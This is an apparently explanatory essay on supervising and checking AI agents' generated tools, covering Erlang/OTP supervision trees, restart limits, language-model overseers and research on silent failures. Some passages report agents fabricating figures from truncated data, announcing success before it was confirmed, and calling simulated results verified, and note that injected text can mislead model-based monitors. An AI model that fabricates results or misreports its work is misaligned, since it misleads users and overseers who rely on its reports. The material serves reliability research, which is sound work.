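Erlang's maintainers advise against running untrusted code inside the virtual machine, so generated tools have to run outside it. Links don't extend outside the virtual machine, so each tool also needs a go-between process. Armstrong describes this kind of process for outside software, with the go-between translating between Erlang messages and whatever the other program uses. In the examples below, every tool in the tree has a go-between that starts the tool as a separate operating-system process, enforces a time limit, and stops with an error if the tool does.

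### Child specifications

To restart a process, a supervisor needs instructions for starting it. In OTP, the standard set of libraries for Erlang systems, a list of child specifications provides these instructions. According to Erlang/OTP's design guide *Supervisor Behaviour*, each specification identifies a child process and the function call that starts it. It can also set when to restart the child and how long to wait for it to stop. The supervisor starts children in list order and stops them in reverse order.

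A child can be permanent, transient or temporary:

- The supervisor always restarts a permanent child. This suits a tool that should be available at all times, such as the function that reads amounts.
- It restarts a transient child only after an abnormal exit. This suits a job that should end by itself, such as converting one folder of scans.
- It never restarts a temporary child, even if it stopped the child itself while restarting others. A script that answers a single question could be temporary, because the agent can always write another.

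The default restart type is permanent, which is a poor choice for generated scripts. If a harness registered a one-off script without choosing a type, the supervisor would restart it every time it finished successfully. Those restarts count towards the limit described below, so a script with no defect could bring down its supervisor. The Erlang/OTP documentation warns of the same effect for supervisors that shut themselves down once their work is complete.

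To stop a child, the supervisor sends it a request, waits five seconds by default, and kills it if it is still running. *Who Supervises The Supervisors?*, a chapter of the tutorial Learn You Some Erlang, presents forced killing as the answer to processes that are stuck and won't stop correctly. A programmer can set an unlimited wait instead, but then the whole tree can't shut down until that child's clean-up code finishes. That setting would be risky for a generated tool whose clean-up code nobody has read.

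A supervisor usually responds the same way whatever caused the crash, whether a missing file or a full disk. Fritchie (2003), in *Let some other process fix the error (Long)*, a message on the Erlang mailing list, noted that the reason matters for the log but affects the supervisor only if the child's settings allow it to end without a restart.

### One tree of tools under three strategies

Suppose a supervisor starts three permanent children in this order. The scan reader turns scanned invoices into text and keeps the texts in memory. The amount reader takes each text and adds the amount due to a numbered list. The payment script works through that list by position. An invoice for "1.250,00 EUR" arrives and the amount reader crashes. What happens next depends on the strategy the programmer chose for the supervisor.

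Under one_for_one, the supervisor restarts only the amount reader, which would be fine if the tools were independent. But the restarted reader has an empty list, while the payment script is still at, say, position 40. The script might find nothing there, or later find an amount that belongs to a different invoice.

Under one_for_all, the supervisor stops the other two tools and then restarts all three. No tool keeps an outdated position, but the scan reader loses its texts and has to process the folder again.

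Under rest_for_one, the supervisor also stops the children that started after the one that crashed. It restarts the amount reader and the payment script, while the scan reader keeps running and keeps its texts. This strategy fits the example best, because each tool depends only on those before it.

| Strategy | Restarts if the scan reader crashes | Restarts if the amount reader crashes | Restarts if the payment script crashes |
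|---|---|---|---|
| one_for_one | Scan reader | Amount reader | Payment script |
| rest_for_one | All three | Amount reader, payment script | Payment script |
| one_for_all | All three | All three | All three |

Armstrong's thesis describes two of these strategies more generally. "Or" supervision, which corresponds to one_for_one, restarts only the failed process and is for independent work. "And" supervision, which corresponds to one_for_all, restarts the whole group and is for processes that depend on each other. Either way, the programmer has to know which processes depend on which. This may be impossible with generated tools, because the programmer sets the strategy before the tools exist.

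Rest_for_one also relies on start order to represent dependence. If the agent wrote the payment script on Monday and a new amount reader on Tuesday, the reader would come later in the order, so its crash would leave the payment script running with outdated positions.

### How many restarts to allow

If the payment script requests the same invoice again, the amount reader will crash again. To prevent an endless loop, each supervisor has a restart intensity, the number of restarts it allows within a set period. The default is 1 restart in 5 seconds. A second crash within those 5 seconds exceeds the limit, so the supervisor stops all its children and then itself. The limit covers all the children together, so two tools that crash once each can also exceed it.

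The supervisor one level up then either restarts the failed supervisor, along with its original children, or stops as well. *Supervision Principles*, an early version of the Erlang/OTP documentation, describes this as passing responsibility up the tree when one level cannot correct an error. If the top supervisor stops, the application ends.

A supervisor will tolerate restarts indefinitely at a rate equal to the maximum number of restarts divided by the period. Limits of 5 restarts in 30 seconds, 1 in 6 and 10 in 60 all sustain one restart every 6 seconds, but they allow different bursts. With 1 in 6, the supervisor can't make even two attempts in quick succession, though two might be enough to get past a brief network fault.

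The Erlang/OTP documentation also warns against very short or very long periods. A limit of 10 restarts in 1 second allows up to 864,000 restarts a day for as long as the fault lasts. With a limit of 5 in an hour, a single crash almost an hour after a burst of five makes the supervisor give up, although the two incidents may be unrelated. The documentation recommends a period of 5 or 10 minutes in this case.

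A slow crash loop can stay below the restart limit. If the limit is 5 restarts in 30 seconds, a tool that crashes every 7 seconds would restart more than 12,000 times a day without the supervisor giving up. According to the documentation, this is acceptable because the log fills slowly enough for someone to spot the failures and fix them. That is reasonable for a telephone exchange with engineers on duty, but an agent's operator may not know the tool exists.

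Restart limits at different levels multiply. If two levels allow 10 restarts each, a crashing child below them can restart 10 × 10 = 100 times before the top supervisor gives up. The documentation calls this "probably excessive" and suggests allowing at most 3 restarts at the top level. The product is slightly too low because it omits each level's initial start. If the crashes come quickly enough, the child runs 11 × 11 = 121 times.

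Armstrong's thesis also describes a hierarchy of tasks, in which a system that can't perform one task tries a simpler one, carried out by simpler software. At each step, preventing damage becomes more important than providing the full service. For the invoice agent, a simpler task might be to move unreadable invoices into a folder for a person to check. But OTP's restart strategies only repeat the start-up steps in the child specifications, so a programmer would have to write this alternative separately.

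### Tools added while the system runs

A harness could add an agent's new tool to the tree as a child of a running supervisor. The supervisor then treats it like any other child, except that added children are lost if the supervisor itself stops and its parent recreates it. The new supervisor gets its list of children by calling the same initialisation function as the old one, which returns only the specifications the programmer wrote.

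Suppose the agent has added twelve tools under a supervisor with the default restart limit, and one of them crashes twice within five seconds. The supervisor stops all twelve tools and then itself. Its parent starts a replacement supervisor, which has none of the twelve. The supervision tree is running normally again, and the new supervisor does not report the missing tools. The agent finds out when it next calls one of the eleven tools that had been working.

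The code may still be on disk, so a harness could keep its own list of tools and add them again. The laboratory server described earlier similarly reloads saved tools after a restart. But reloading also restores the faulty tool, which can restart the crash loop. If the added tools are not reloaded, the loop at least ends. In the two-level example, an added tool would run 11 times rather than 121, because the recreated supervisor would not start it.

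Deletions are lost in the same way. If the harness removes one of the programmer's original tools because it is faulty, that tool returns when the supervisor is recreated.

### Supervision outside Erlang

Most agent harnesses use other languages, for which many imitations of OTP exist. In *Supervision Without Blocking*, Uwejan and Dogdu (2026) examined four for Rust, including their own framework and three others, ractor, actix and bastion. Reviewers read the full source code of the researchers' framework without seeing its design documents. For each defect, they had to cite the exact line and a sequence of events that would lead to a failure. This review and the comparison of the other three frameworks revealed 24 classes of defect.

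Eight of the 24 have the same root cause. An OTP supervisor is a single process that handles one event at a time. If a child crashes just as an operator asks to stop it, the supervisor finishes handling one event before starting on the other, and it can't respond to anything else in the meantime. A supervisor that doesn't block stays responsive, but several half-finished operations may then use the same records. Its programmers must write explicit code to get the consistency that blocking gives OTP, and they can get this wrong.

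In the researchers' own framework, if a stop request arrived while a crash report was still queued, the supervisor recorded the crash as a deliberate stop. The crash didn't count towards the restart limit, so a crash loop could continue without reaching it. In one configuration, the same mistake permanently deleted the specification of a worker that the supervisor should have restarted. A late report about an old instance of a child could also cause the supervisor to mark its healthy replacement as dead.

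The other frameworks also had code that could lose notices of crashes and restarts, and code that could leave children running after their supervisor was gone. The coding agent whose stop tool reported success while the process kept running had a similar problem.

Uwejan and Dogdu redesigned their framework so that the supervisor holds the outcome of each child instead of waiting for a message about it. Each new instance of a child gets its own number. The framework passes 241 tests. For two of the defect classes, the researchers restored the old code and confirmed that the tests then failed. They measured correctness but not speed. They audited their own work, and they describe the 24 defect classes as a lower bound.

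The redesign cannot stop code that never yields control to the scheduler. Erlang's virtual machine can interrupt and kill a process at any time, but the Rust frameworks use cooperative schedulers, where each task runs until it yields. A supervisor can stop a task only when it yields, so neither the stop signal nor the forced abort can end an endless loop that never does. According to Uwejan and Dogdu, no cooperative runtime can solve this problem. Running each generated tool as a separate operating-system process avoids it, because the kernel can end the process whatever its code is doing.

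*Turn* (Kizito, 2026) presents a programming language for agents that copies Erlang's links but has a cooperative scheduler. A process can start another process linked to it. If either ends, the virtual machine puts a message with the reason in the other's mailbox. In the main example, a "committee chair" process starts two analyst processes linked to it to assess an investment, and receives a message if either crashes.

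The chair decides what to do about the crash, but it also fetches the market data and writes the final memo. It is not a supervisor in Armstrong's sense, because a fault in its own work could disable the recovery. The paper describes no restart limit. Once a Turn process begins a step, it runs until it finishes or suspends itself, so code that never yields is a problem here too.

Kizito tested the language in five experiments, on credentials, confidence scores, context, memory and saved state. All the tests passed, but none of them crashed a linked process to see whether its partner recovered. The only related measurement is the average time to start a process, 2.21 microseconds.

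### Language models as supervisors

In writing about agents, "supervisor" often means a language model that reads another model's work and judges it. An OTP supervisor, by contrast, receives only an exit signal and responds according to a few settings. A language model can read what the agent did and may detect that it is repeating steps without making progress, even though nothing has crashed. But it can be wrong, and it may judge the same situation differently the next time.

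The self-improving coding agent of Robeyns and colleagues has an overseer that makes regular checks. At each check, it receives an outline of which agents called which others, along with their messages and tool calls, with long content shortened. Its instructions say that some agents legitimately take a long time. It must warn an agent at least once before cancelling it, and must then explain the cancellation to the parent agent that started it. In a sample judgement, the overseer cancels an agent that kept looping while trying to install a program, and suggests that the parent start another with clearer instructions.

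An exit signal could not have revealed that loop, because each command may have ended normally. But the overseer can miss evidence in the content that was cut, or cancel an agent that is making slow progress. Its prompt recommends cancelling sparingly, since a replacement often has to start from scratch. The overseer also runs in a thread of the program it watches, so it would stop if that program crashed. Each benchmark problem has a fixed 300-second time limit as a backstop that doesn't depend on the overseer's judgement. The researchers did not measure how much the overseer contributed or how often it was right.

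*VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) describes a system that reads an agent's log after the event. Fixed rules give each log entry an emotional label, such as "frustration" for a failure or "relief" for a success, and an intensity that fades over time. More rules turn the labels into a list of the agent's strengths and problems. The system then proposes changes to the agent's prompt and code.

Cruz tested VIGIL on a reminder agent built for the test. In all 12 cases in the log, the agent announced success before the reminder service had confirmed the reminder. Confirmation took 97 seconds on average. No exception occurred, so an OTP supervisor would not have acted. VIGIL identified the problem and proposed waiting for confirmation. After the changes, none of the 12 announcements was premature.

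VIGIL found this fault using fixed rules, not a language model. It could detect more than an OTP supervisor because it read a log of what the agent had done, whereas an exit signal contains only the reason a process ended. The test is weak evidence that VIGIL would find other faults, because the software already included a repair strategy for missing confirmations. VIGIL also relies on the agent's own log, so it can't take into account events that the agent doesn't record.

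VIGIL's own diagnostic tool also crashed, because one function received the same argument twice. VIGIL reported the exact error, produced a rougher diagnosis from saved data and suggested a fix. Cruz calls this self-repair, but a person made the fix and reran the system. VIGIL runs only when someone starts it, so it can't stop a fault while it is happening.

| | OTP supervisor | Overseer of Robeyns and colleagues | VIGIL |
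|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for action | Exit signals | Shortened record of messages and tool calls | The agent's event log |
| Timing | As soon as a signal arrives | Every 30 seconds or on key events | When someone runs it |
| What it can detect | Crashes, and hangs if a timer turns them into crashes | Loops, repeated work, drift from the task | Delays and failures that appear in the log |
| Response | Restart, or stop and pass the failure up | Warn or cancel | Propose changes to the prompt and code |
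| How it can fail | Repeats a useless restart; misses any fault that causes no crash | Misjudges the work, or misses what was cut | Lacks a rule for the fault, or the log omits it |

### A design with both kinds of supervisor

*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) proposes a way of organising groups of agents that combines a fixed restart policy with supervision by models. Some agents do the work, others supervise it, and others review proposed changes. A supervising agent can inspect records, report a problem with evidence, or halt a task, but it can't change the work. A reviewing agent decides how to recover, and ordinary software, called the Workflow Protocol, carries out the decision. A supervising agent that misjudges a problem therefore can't alter the work directly, though it could still halt a sound task.

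Zhu's design takes its three restart scopes from OTP. An isolated worker restarts alone, a worker whose output others depend on restarts with them, and workers that share state they can't separate restart as a group. To decide which workers to restart in the second case, OTP uses start order, whereas Zhu's design uses recorded dependencies. If those records are complete, this would avoid the problem of the amount reader that the agent wrote after the payment script.

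When repeated failures reach the restart limit, the system escalates the problem, eventually to a person. The prototype allows 3 restarts, which Zhu says is not a general recommendation. Unlike an OTP supervisor, the system also considers the type of error. It may retry after a temporary timeout, but it should immediately escalate an error that will recur, such as data in the wrong format. For the German invoice, this would avoid the useless restarts if the system classified the error correctly.

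Zhu has built a prototype and run small tests, but reports no results from them. Zhu predicts faster recovery, which later experiments would test by deliberately making workers and stored data fail.

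## Detecting faults that do not crash

A supervisor acts when a process stops. An invoice function that reads "1.250,00" as 1.25 doesn't stop its process, so no supervisor will act on the €1.25 payment, whatever its strategy or restart limit. Something else has to check the result against an independent source for what the amount should be.

### How often generated code fails silently

The share of faults that crash a program varies widely with the kind of work. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) sorts the failed tests of programs that models wrote for algorithmic problems. On problems with known fast solutions, 23.2% of the failures were crashes, 30.2% were time-outs, and 46.6% were wrong answers from programs that ended normally. On NP-complete problems, which have no known fast solution, 44.1% were crashes, 22.7% were time-outs, and 33.2% were wrong answers.

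Syntax and indentation errors made up 46.5% of the crashes. They occurred because the code was incomplete or because the model's explanatory text had ended up inside it. A program with such an error fails on its first run, so even the simplest filter on new tools removes it.

Failures in data analysis are often silent. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examines 580 runs in which DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own work, scored zero. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no problem. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) covers formal specifications, which a model writes for another program to solve. For constraint problems, 39.1% of the failed specifications ran and produced an outcome but described the wrong problem. For planning problems, every failure by the commercially hosted models was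 of this kind.

These percentages describe the mix of failures on benchmarks. They don't indicate how often code fails in ordinary use.

### What agents notice

An agent reads its tools' results, so it might spot a wrong value by itself. Researchers study this through fault injection, deliberately putting faults into a working system and recording what happens.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and trading shares. In most of the 1,920 trials, one tool call went wrong. The tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a renamed parameter, or returned a corrupted value of the right type, such as a number changed by 20 to 60%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a corrupted value. They reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call worked,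 so some of the 58.8% may be luck.

An instruction to briefly check each result made no measurable difference in the one pair of models that received it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, although they changed their next action more often.

A more specific warning does seem to help. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) told agents that tools might fail and described ways to recover. On tasks where a tool returned one well-formed wrong output, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's success rate rose from 6.75% to 43.25%. Even with the warning, agents recovered from wrong outputs less often than from explicit errors, by an average of 37 percentage points across nine models.

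A bad value that goes unnoticed tends to spread to later calls. In the *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests, agents reused the bad value in 42.2% of the follow-up calls they made after a silent failure, but they never reused an error message this way.

Partial data is especially misleading. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents on tasks with real files and databases, and injected faults into 2,100 runs. In one run, a truncated read returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact 38.3% of the time when tools returned truncated data, compared with 15.3% when the operating system denied access to a file. When access was denied, most agents reported that they could not get the data.

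Groups of agents can also handle misrouted messages better than false ones. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng et al., 2026) injected 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems and counted how many previously solved tasks each could still solve. One system, MetaGPT, passes programming work along a fixed sequence of agents. It still solved over 93% of those tasks when the researchers duplicated its messages or sent them to the wrong agents, because its ordinary software filters messages. When they replaced facts in the messages with plausible falsehoods, it solved 45% with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3.

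None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But explicit errors were easier to handle in every experiment.

### Errors that enter early

A silent error in a long run can do damage well before anyone sees a symptom. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the gap between the error and the visible failure was typically two thirds of the run.

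In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure. Agents acted on it in only seven. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent, for example, noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified.

Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, and the researchers have not yet measured its agreement with human annotators. Among the runs that already had a human label, Claude placed the error's entry within one step of that label in 59%. The two labels are defined slightly differently, so perfect agreement was not the goal.

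A text search, which does not depend on Claude's judgement, found that the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge in 26 of 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. This turned a crash into a silent fault, contrary to Armstrong's advice to "let it crash".

### Detectors and their blind spots

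Every detector compares the program's behaviour with some expectation, and it misses any fault that meets the expectation.

| Detector | What it checks | Faults it detects | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Running time against a limit | Hangs | Wrong results delivered on time |
| Heartbeat | Time since the last regular signal | Crashes and hangs in long-running processes | Wrong results; hangs that leave the signal running |
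| Format check | Fields, types and structure | Malformed or incomplete results | Well-formed wrong values |
| Acceptance test | A condition that a good result should meet | Results that break the condition | Wrong results that meet it |
| Vote | Agreement with other versions | Errors that most versions don't share | Errors that most versions share |

A timeout cannot distinguish a hung program from a slow one, so raising the limit to avoid killing slow jobs also lets hung ones run longer. A process meant to run indefinitely has no natural time limit, so it can instead send a heartbeat, a short signal at regular intervals. The supervisor assumes the process has failed after several missed signals. But if one thread sends the heartbeat and another does the work, the signal can continue after the work has stopped.

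A format check that requires the amount due to be a positive number with two decimal places would accept 1.25. Kraishan's corrupted values kept their original type and structure, so such a check would have accepted almost all of them.

Format checks take little compute and return the same result every time for the same input. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) separates these deterministic checks from checks that need a language model. Model-based checks can cover meaning, such as whether a summary has kept the user's instructions, but they take more compute, and an attacker can put instructions for the model in the text it reads.

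### Acceptance tests and recovery blocks

Brian Randell introduced the recovery block in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1975). It uses an acceptance test to detect faults that would otherwise go unnoticed, and spare versions of a program to recover from them. The system saves its state, runs the main version and tests the result. If the result fails, the system restores the saved state and runs a differently written version. If no version passes, the block reports an error to the program that called it.

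An acceptance test can reject a wrong result without having the right answer to compare it with. For the invoice function, it could check that the items add up to the amount due. Suppose the German invoice lists items of "1.000,00" and "250,00" and a total of "1.250,00". The function deletes the commas and reads the items as 1 and 25,000 and the total as 1.25. The items don't add up to the total, so the test rejects the result.

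If the invoice has a single item of "1.250,00", the function reads both the item and the total as 1.25, and the test passes. The test uses numbers from the faulty function, so it can share that function's error. Comparing the numbers with the company's own purchase order would catch both cases, as long as other software had recorded the order correctly.

Kaynar and colleagues tested a monitor that resembles an acceptance test. It uses ordinary code to check whether the main values in an agent's answer appear in any tool output, and it recalculates sums and averages from the data the agent retrieved. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once. A stronger language model also checks for problems during the run and whether the answer fits the question. Together, these measures reduced the share of fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised the share of correct ones from 45.6%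 to 56.3%.

An early version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 against 46). Code was better suited to checking answers because most tool outputs were structured data. But the $32,000 revenue figure would probably have passed the recalculation, because it was the correct sum of the rows the agent had received.

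A test can also check the wrong property. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes agent-written code that contained security faults but passed its tests, which did not cover security. In 24.7% of the cases, the agent had kept a dangerous function call from the existing code, and in 12.9% it had left out a security measure that the task required.

### When the agent writes both the code and the test

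Agents often write tests for their own code. These tests can catch code that doesn't do what the model intended, but they are much less useful when the model has misunderstood the task, because the tests are likely to contain the same misunderstanding. If the model assumes that commas always separate thousands, it will probably test an invoice function on "1,250.00". It might even include "1.250,00" and give 1.25 as the expected result instead of 1250.

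*Confident and Wrong* (2026) compares the wrong fixes that a coding agent produced in five attempts at the same software issue. The fixes were nearly identical, which suggests that the agent consistently misread the issue rather than making random mistakes. The study did not compare tests, but all five fixes would probably pass a test based on the same misreading.

A separate reviewing agent may detect more of these faults. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* reports that an added inspector recovered up to 96.4% of the errors that faulty agents made, but the researchers had introduced those errors on purpose. The figure is probably too high for generated code, because a reviewer that uses the same model as the programming agent may share its natural mistakes.

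A reviewer's instructions can also stop it from catching faults. Jia and colleagues told the judge in one system to trust another agent's answers without checking them, then put errors into those answers. With GPT-5 as the model, the system solved only 6% of the tasks it had solved before. With the weaker DeepSeek-V3, it solved 71%, because the judge often ignored the instruction. An agent that can edit its reviewer's prompt can cause the same failure by accident.

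The safest expected results come from outside the model, such as the labelled cases that the industrial alarm system uses to validate its tools. Such outside results are harder to get for a tool the agent has just invented.

### Voting among versions

Another way to detect a wrong value is to run several versions of a program and take the majority result. Unlike an acceptance test, a vote doesn't require anyone to state in advance what a good result looks like, but it works only if the versions make different mistakes.

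Suppose a harness runs three versions of the invoice function, each wrong on 10% of invoices. If their errors are independent, the probabilities are as follows.

| Number of wrong versions | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9³ | 72.9% |
| 1 | 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² | 24.3% |
| 2 | 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1³ | 0.1% |

At least two versions are wrong on 2.8% of invoices. If wrong versions always give the same wrong answer, the vote is wrong on all of these invoices, which is still much better than a single version's 10%. If their wrong answers always differ, no answer has a majority on these invoices, so the harness can stop and report a problem.

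If the errors always coincide, all three versions fail on the same 10% of invoices, and the vote is no better than a single version. The vote can even be worse than a single version if errors always occur in exactly two versions at once. If each pair fails together on 5% of invoices, each version is still wrong on 10% of invoices, but the majority is wrong on 15%.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran each version on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independence would predict. Some inputs were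 harder than others, and programmers working separately made equivalent mistakes on them.

Language models also share errors. *Confident and Wrong* lists the tasks on which GPT-5 or Llama 4 produced a wrong fix without any sign of failure, and both models did so on 49% of them. At least three of the four models tested failed this way on seven tasks, while only one did on another 16. Using different models would therefore have helped with only some tasks. Running one model several times would have helped less, since a model tended to repeat the same wrong fix.

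### Testing the Six Sigma claim

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) uses voting to make cheap models more reliable. The system divides a task into small actions and gets five answers for each, using several models. It groups answers with similar meanings and chooses one from the largest group. If the vote is too close, it requests more answers, up to 13. The researchers report that voting among models with a 5% error rate can reduce errors to 3.4 per million actions, the target of the Six Sigma method in manufacturing.

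The paper's appendix calculates that figure from the formula for independent errors, not from observed errors. The formula actually gives about 1 error per million for 13 answers, but the system doesn't always request 13. It accepts a wrong answer immediately if at least four of the first five answers agree on it. If errors were independent and all wrong answers were the same, this would happen about 30 times per million.

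Shared errors make a much larger difference. Patel and colleagues estimate the error rate of a vote with correlated errors as

P = (1 − ρ) × P_ind + ρ × p

Here p is the error rate of one model, P_ind is the error rate of the vote if errors are independent, and ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. The measured correlation between different families of models was about 0.08. With p at 5%, the second term alone is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million, which is more than a thousand times the reported figure.

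The paper concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of up to about 0.99, but its own formula gives a maximum below 0.0001 for 13 answers. The formula also does not describe the worst case, because it assumes that errors are either independent or common to every model. The earlier example, in which two of three versions always fail together, does worse than the formula predicts.

The evidence doesn't support the claimed rate of 3.4 errors per million. Voting may still help a great deal, since even 4,000 errors per million is far fewer than a single model's 50,000.

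### Crashes, wrong values and lies

Patel and colleagues also propose treating model errors as crash faults, because models do not deliberately try to defeat the vote. But the lack of intent does not make an error visible to the harness. A model that returns a wrong answer has not stopped, and the harness can't tell from that answer alone that anything is wrong.

The distinction affects how many replicas (copies or versions doing the same job) a system needs in order to tolerate f faulty ones.

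| Problem | Replicas needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some replicas stop, and the harness needs one answer | f + 1 | At least one replica still answers |
| Some replicas stop, and the rest must maintain a shared record | 2f + 1 | A majority is still running |
| Some replicas return wrong values to a trusted voter | 2f + 1 | The correct answers outnumber the wrong ones |
| Some replicas lie, and the others must agree without a trusted voter | 3f + 1 | A liar can tell different replicas different things |

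The Six Sigma Agent needs 2f + 1 answers to tolerate f wrong ones because a central judge receives every answer, not because the errors are crash faults. With five answers, it can tolerate two wrong ones if the other three agree and the voter works correctly. The voter is therefore part of the trusted computing base. It includes a language model, which makes the final choice within the largest group of answers.

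The last row of the table describes Byzantine faults, in which a replica can behave in any way. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. Suppose three agents must agree on whether to pay an invoice. Agent B tells agent A to pay, but agent C tells A that B said not to. If messages carry no signatures, A can't tell whether B gave two different orders or C is lying about what B said. With a fourth agent, A can compare enough reports to settle the question, as long as only one agent is lying.

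*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) applies this model to groups of language-model agents that exchange messages directly. Its method gives more weight to agents with higher measured confidence, and the paper reports that these groups were more reliable than groups of traditional agents. The weighting works only if confidence is a good guide to correctness, but the agents that fabricated answers in the tests by Kaynar and colleagues stated them as fact.

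A harness that collects all the results itself doesn't need 3f + 1 replicas, because no agent can send different results to different voters. But all these replica counts are sufficient only if at most f replicas are faulty. If every version of the invoice function misreads German numbers, adding more versions with the same fault only increases the majority for the wrong amount, €1.25.

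## Restart, retry and repair

When a supervisor or a check notices a fault, the usual first step is to restart the faulty part without finding out what went wrong. This makes sense if the fault is transient and so probably won't recur, the restart leaves the part in a clean state, and restarting takes less time and effort than diagnosis. Engineers developed the practice on systems where all three assumptions were mostly true, but they are less likely to hold for a function that a model wrote a few minutes ago.

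### Transient and repeatable bugs

Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, divided software bugs into two kinds. A "Bohrbug", named after Bohr's model of the atom, makes the same operation fail every time. A "Heisenbug", named after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, tends to disappear when someone looks for it or retries the operation. It may occur only after a rare device fault or when two processes reach the same data in an unlucky order.

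Gray conjectured that most bugs in production software were Heisenbugs, and tested this using error logs from several dozen fault-tolerant Tandem computers. The logs recorded faults in the spooler, a program that queues print jobs. When a spooler process detected a fault, it stopped and a second process retried the operation. Gray counted the fault as a Heisenbug if the retry succeeded and as a Bohrbug if it failed. Only one of the 132 faults was a Bohrbug.

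But Gray made this conjecture about mature software. Design reviews, several rounds of testing and months or years of use remove most of the bugs that fail on every retry, so the ones left are mainly Heisenbugs. Generated code may have had none of this. In Gray's own figures, recurring problems in new products caused about a third of the 166 system failures reported to Tandem over seven months. The spooler count also omits silent faults, because a fault entered the log only if a process detected it.

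The proportion of Heisenbugs in generated code is therefore probably much lower than 131 in 132. Some failures in generated code are still transient, because the code depends on networks and other programs. *RELAY* (2026) describes a system that tries to make old versions of software build again. In 2 of 15 selected cases, the software built on a second run without any repair.

Agents occasionally mistake a transient fault for a permanent one. In one test in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a tool failed temporarily while coding agents were fixing programs. In ten of 816 runs, the agent handed the task back with no fix, although it still had a way to make one.

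### Starting from a clean state

Most programs can either shut down properly, saving their data first, or crash. In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) argued for keeping only the crash. A crash-only program always stops by crashing and always starts by recovering from a crash. This design suits generated tools because they can be stopped from outside, for example with the operating-system command that kills a process, without relying on their own code. The recovery code also runs at every start, so its bugs come to light sooner than if it ran only in emergencies.

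Crashing a system and restarting it can also be faster than a clean reboot. In what Candea and Fox call a casual comparison, Windows XP took 61 seconds to shut down and start again, but 48 seconds to come back after a crash, without losing important data.

For a restart to be safe, the program has to keep all its important data in a separate store that survives crashes, such as a database. Calls between components need time limits, and each request has to contain enough information for a new instance to take it over. A harness can impose an off switch and time limits on generated code, but it has less control over where the code keeps its data. The scan reader described earlier keeps its texts in memory, so it would lose them in a restart.

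Once data is moved out of the program, a restart no longer cleans it. Gray's answer was the transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. If a process fails halfway through, the database undoes the unfinished changes and a new process starts the work again. But changes from a completed transaction remain even if they are wrong. If the invoice function has already completed a transaction that wrongly records €1.25, the restarted function will find €1.25 in the database.

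An agent's state also includes its plans and beliefs, which may be the problem. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed agent runs described earlier. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

### Restarting before diagnosing

The best measurements of how long restarting takes come from Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues (2004), in *Microreboot*. They modified an online auction application so that each component could restart separately, which they call a microreboot. With 500 simulated users on the site, the average recovery times were as follows.

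| What restarts | Recovery time |
|---|---|
| A single component | 0.41 to 0.60 seconds |
| Five components that depend on each other | 0.83 seconds |
| The component that produces the web pages | 1.03 seconds |
| The whole application | 7.7 seconds |
| The process that runs the application | 19.1 seconds |

The researchers then injected three faults. Restarting the whole process caused an average of 3,917 failed requests per fault, while microreboots caused 78. In a separate test, 102 requests failed in the first second that the system left a fault untreated. Spending even one second on diagnosis could therefore cause more failed requests than immediately restarting the component most likely to be faulty.

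Restarting the wrong component also loses few requests. A process restart lost 3,917 requests and a microreboot lost 78, so the system could microreboot 49 healthy components for every faulty one, a false alarm rate of 98%, and still lose no more requests than a single process restart. The recovery software restarts the suspected component first and then, if the failures continue, progressively larger parts of the system, up to the operating system. It calls a person if that doesn't help or if the same failures keep coming back.

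Microreboots restored service after 19 of the 26 kinds of fault that the researchers tested, including deadlocks, infinite loops and memory leaks. But the database could still need manual repair after four of the 19, all of which involved replacing correct data with a plausible wrong value. To detect such faults, the researchers also sent every request to a healthy copy of the application and compared the answers. Only this comparison could reveal a changed dollar amount in a bid. A harness can't make the same comparison for a tool that the agent has just invented, because it has no healthy copy of the tool.

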